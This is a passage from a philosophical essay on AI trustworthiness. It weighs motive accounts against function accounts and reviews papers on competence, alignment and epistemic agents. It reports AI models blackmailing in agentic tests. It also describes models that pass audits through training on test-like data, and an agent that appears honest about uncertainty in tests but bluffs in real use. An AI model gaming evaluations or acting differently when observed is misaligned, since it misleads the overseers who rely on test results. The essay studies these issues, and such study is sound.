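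### Same score, different disposition

The model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases and the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice both misbehaved about 1% of the time. If an assessor's list required a rate below 2% on these tests, both would pass. The models still performed differently elsewhere, which the assessor could have anticipated by asking how each came to score so well.

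This is a reason to demand an explanation as well as a list. Adding the audit to the list would distinguish these two models, but a developer could then train on the audit, and the assessor would face the same question about the new score.

The function account can easily accommodate this because it treats trustworthiness as a disposition, so two models with the same scores can differ in trustworthiness itself.

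The experiments show that the cause of a model's good behaviour matters for predicting what it will do, but that cause need not be a motive. ALVINN, the vehicle that steered by a ditch, failed when the ditch changed sides, and we can explain that failure without attributing motives to it. The experiments don't show that the model trained on advice behaves better because it has better motives, which is how a motive account might explain the difference.

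Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail doesn't depend on motives either. They think Anthropic's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, didn't cover situations where the model uses tools on its own, so the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. This looks like a gap in what the model had learned, which developers can close with better training data.

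Someone who accepts a motive account could reply that training on reasons worked because it taught the model to care about them. That is possible, but a less ambitious explanation is that the reasons may have shown the model which features of an ethical problem matter. Students who see worked solutions usually do better on new problems than students who see only the answers, for the same reason. The reasons in the training data were also explanations addressed to the user, and the team had switched off the model's private reasoning. So we can't infer that the model acts on these reasons just because it has learned to give them.

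Nor do the experiments refute motive accounts, since they measure only behaviour, and for Baier goodwill matters even where behaviour is the same.

### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that users should consider both competence and alignment. Competence is the ability to do the task. Alignment concerns whether the interests, values or incentives of the assistant, its developer and the user fit together. Both the assistant and the developer have to meet these conditions, since a good assistant from a company that profits from misleading its users would still be a risk.

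Manzini and colleagues do explain why these two items belong together. When we trust someone with a task, we expect them to be both able and willing to do it, and they can let us down in either way. An assistant that organises a birthday party may choose the venue and pay for it from the user's bank account. The user doesn't specify each step in advance, so even a skilled assistant can depart from what they want. The explanation also predicts that alignment will matter more where an assistant has more freedom. This is close to Baier's point about discretion, but it doesn't require the assistant to have goodwill.

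The account is less convincing about what separates trust from reliance. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems may have no motives or commitments. They argue that the concept of trust still applies because these systems are complex and hard to predict, and uncertainty is part of trust. But sailors are also uncertain about the weather, and they don't feel betrayed by a storm. The difference seems more likely to lie in the normative expectations people have of developers.

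The account also covers only users' trust. An assistant could be competent and perfectly aligned with an employer who wants to reject older applicants. The employer would have good reason to trust it, but the applicants wouldn't. To include fairness to the applicants, the account would need a criterion for whose interests count besides the user's.

Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices and governance by third parties. Each level can help the payroll company assess a different explanation of the clean year. The design includes the training, which affects the model's disposition. The developer's practices include how carefully it monitors the model. An outside review like METR's can check whether the developer's explanation is right.

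These three levels are not additional properties that make an assistant trustworthy. Manzini and colleagues say in a footnote that what ultimately matters is whether the assistant actually is trustworthy, but that users have to act on the evidence they have.

### Systems that shape what people know

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower group of systems, called epistemic agents. It defines these as systems that can pursue goals such as acquiring knowledge or avoiding error without sustained human input, and that actively shape the information around them. Examples could include an AI system that runs its own experiments, or one that decides which records remain easy to find in an archive.

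Marchal and colleagues argue that such an agent should be demonstrably competent, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous in its behaviour. It should also be aligned with people's epistemic goals and have outside support, such as technical records of where information came from.

This list is new, but the idea it starts from can explain much of it. Nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people depend on scientists, journalists and others for most of what they know. People who can't check a claim need the source to be right, which is a reason to require competence. They also need it not to hide its uncertainty, which is presumably part of epistemic virtue. Even a good source makes mistakes, and somebody has to be able to discover them, which is a reason to require falsifiability.

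Falsifiability still seems to be evidence of trustworthiness, as explainability is in the pneumonia model. But if an agent's task is to contribute to science, making claims that others can test is part of the task, as explaining a rejection can be part of credit scoring.

The third property has a different problem, which is that test results alone wouldn't show whether an agent had it. Marchal and colleagues set aside whether AI systems have justified beliefs and look at what the systems do, an approach they compare in a footnote with reliabilism, the view behind Durán and Formanek's account of computer simulations. By asking for virtuous *behaviour*, they avoid having to show that a machine has a character. But an agent could admit uncertainty in every test because it had trained on similar questions, and then bluff when a historian asks about an obscure treaty. The property therefore has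 to be a disposition that extends to the historian's question.
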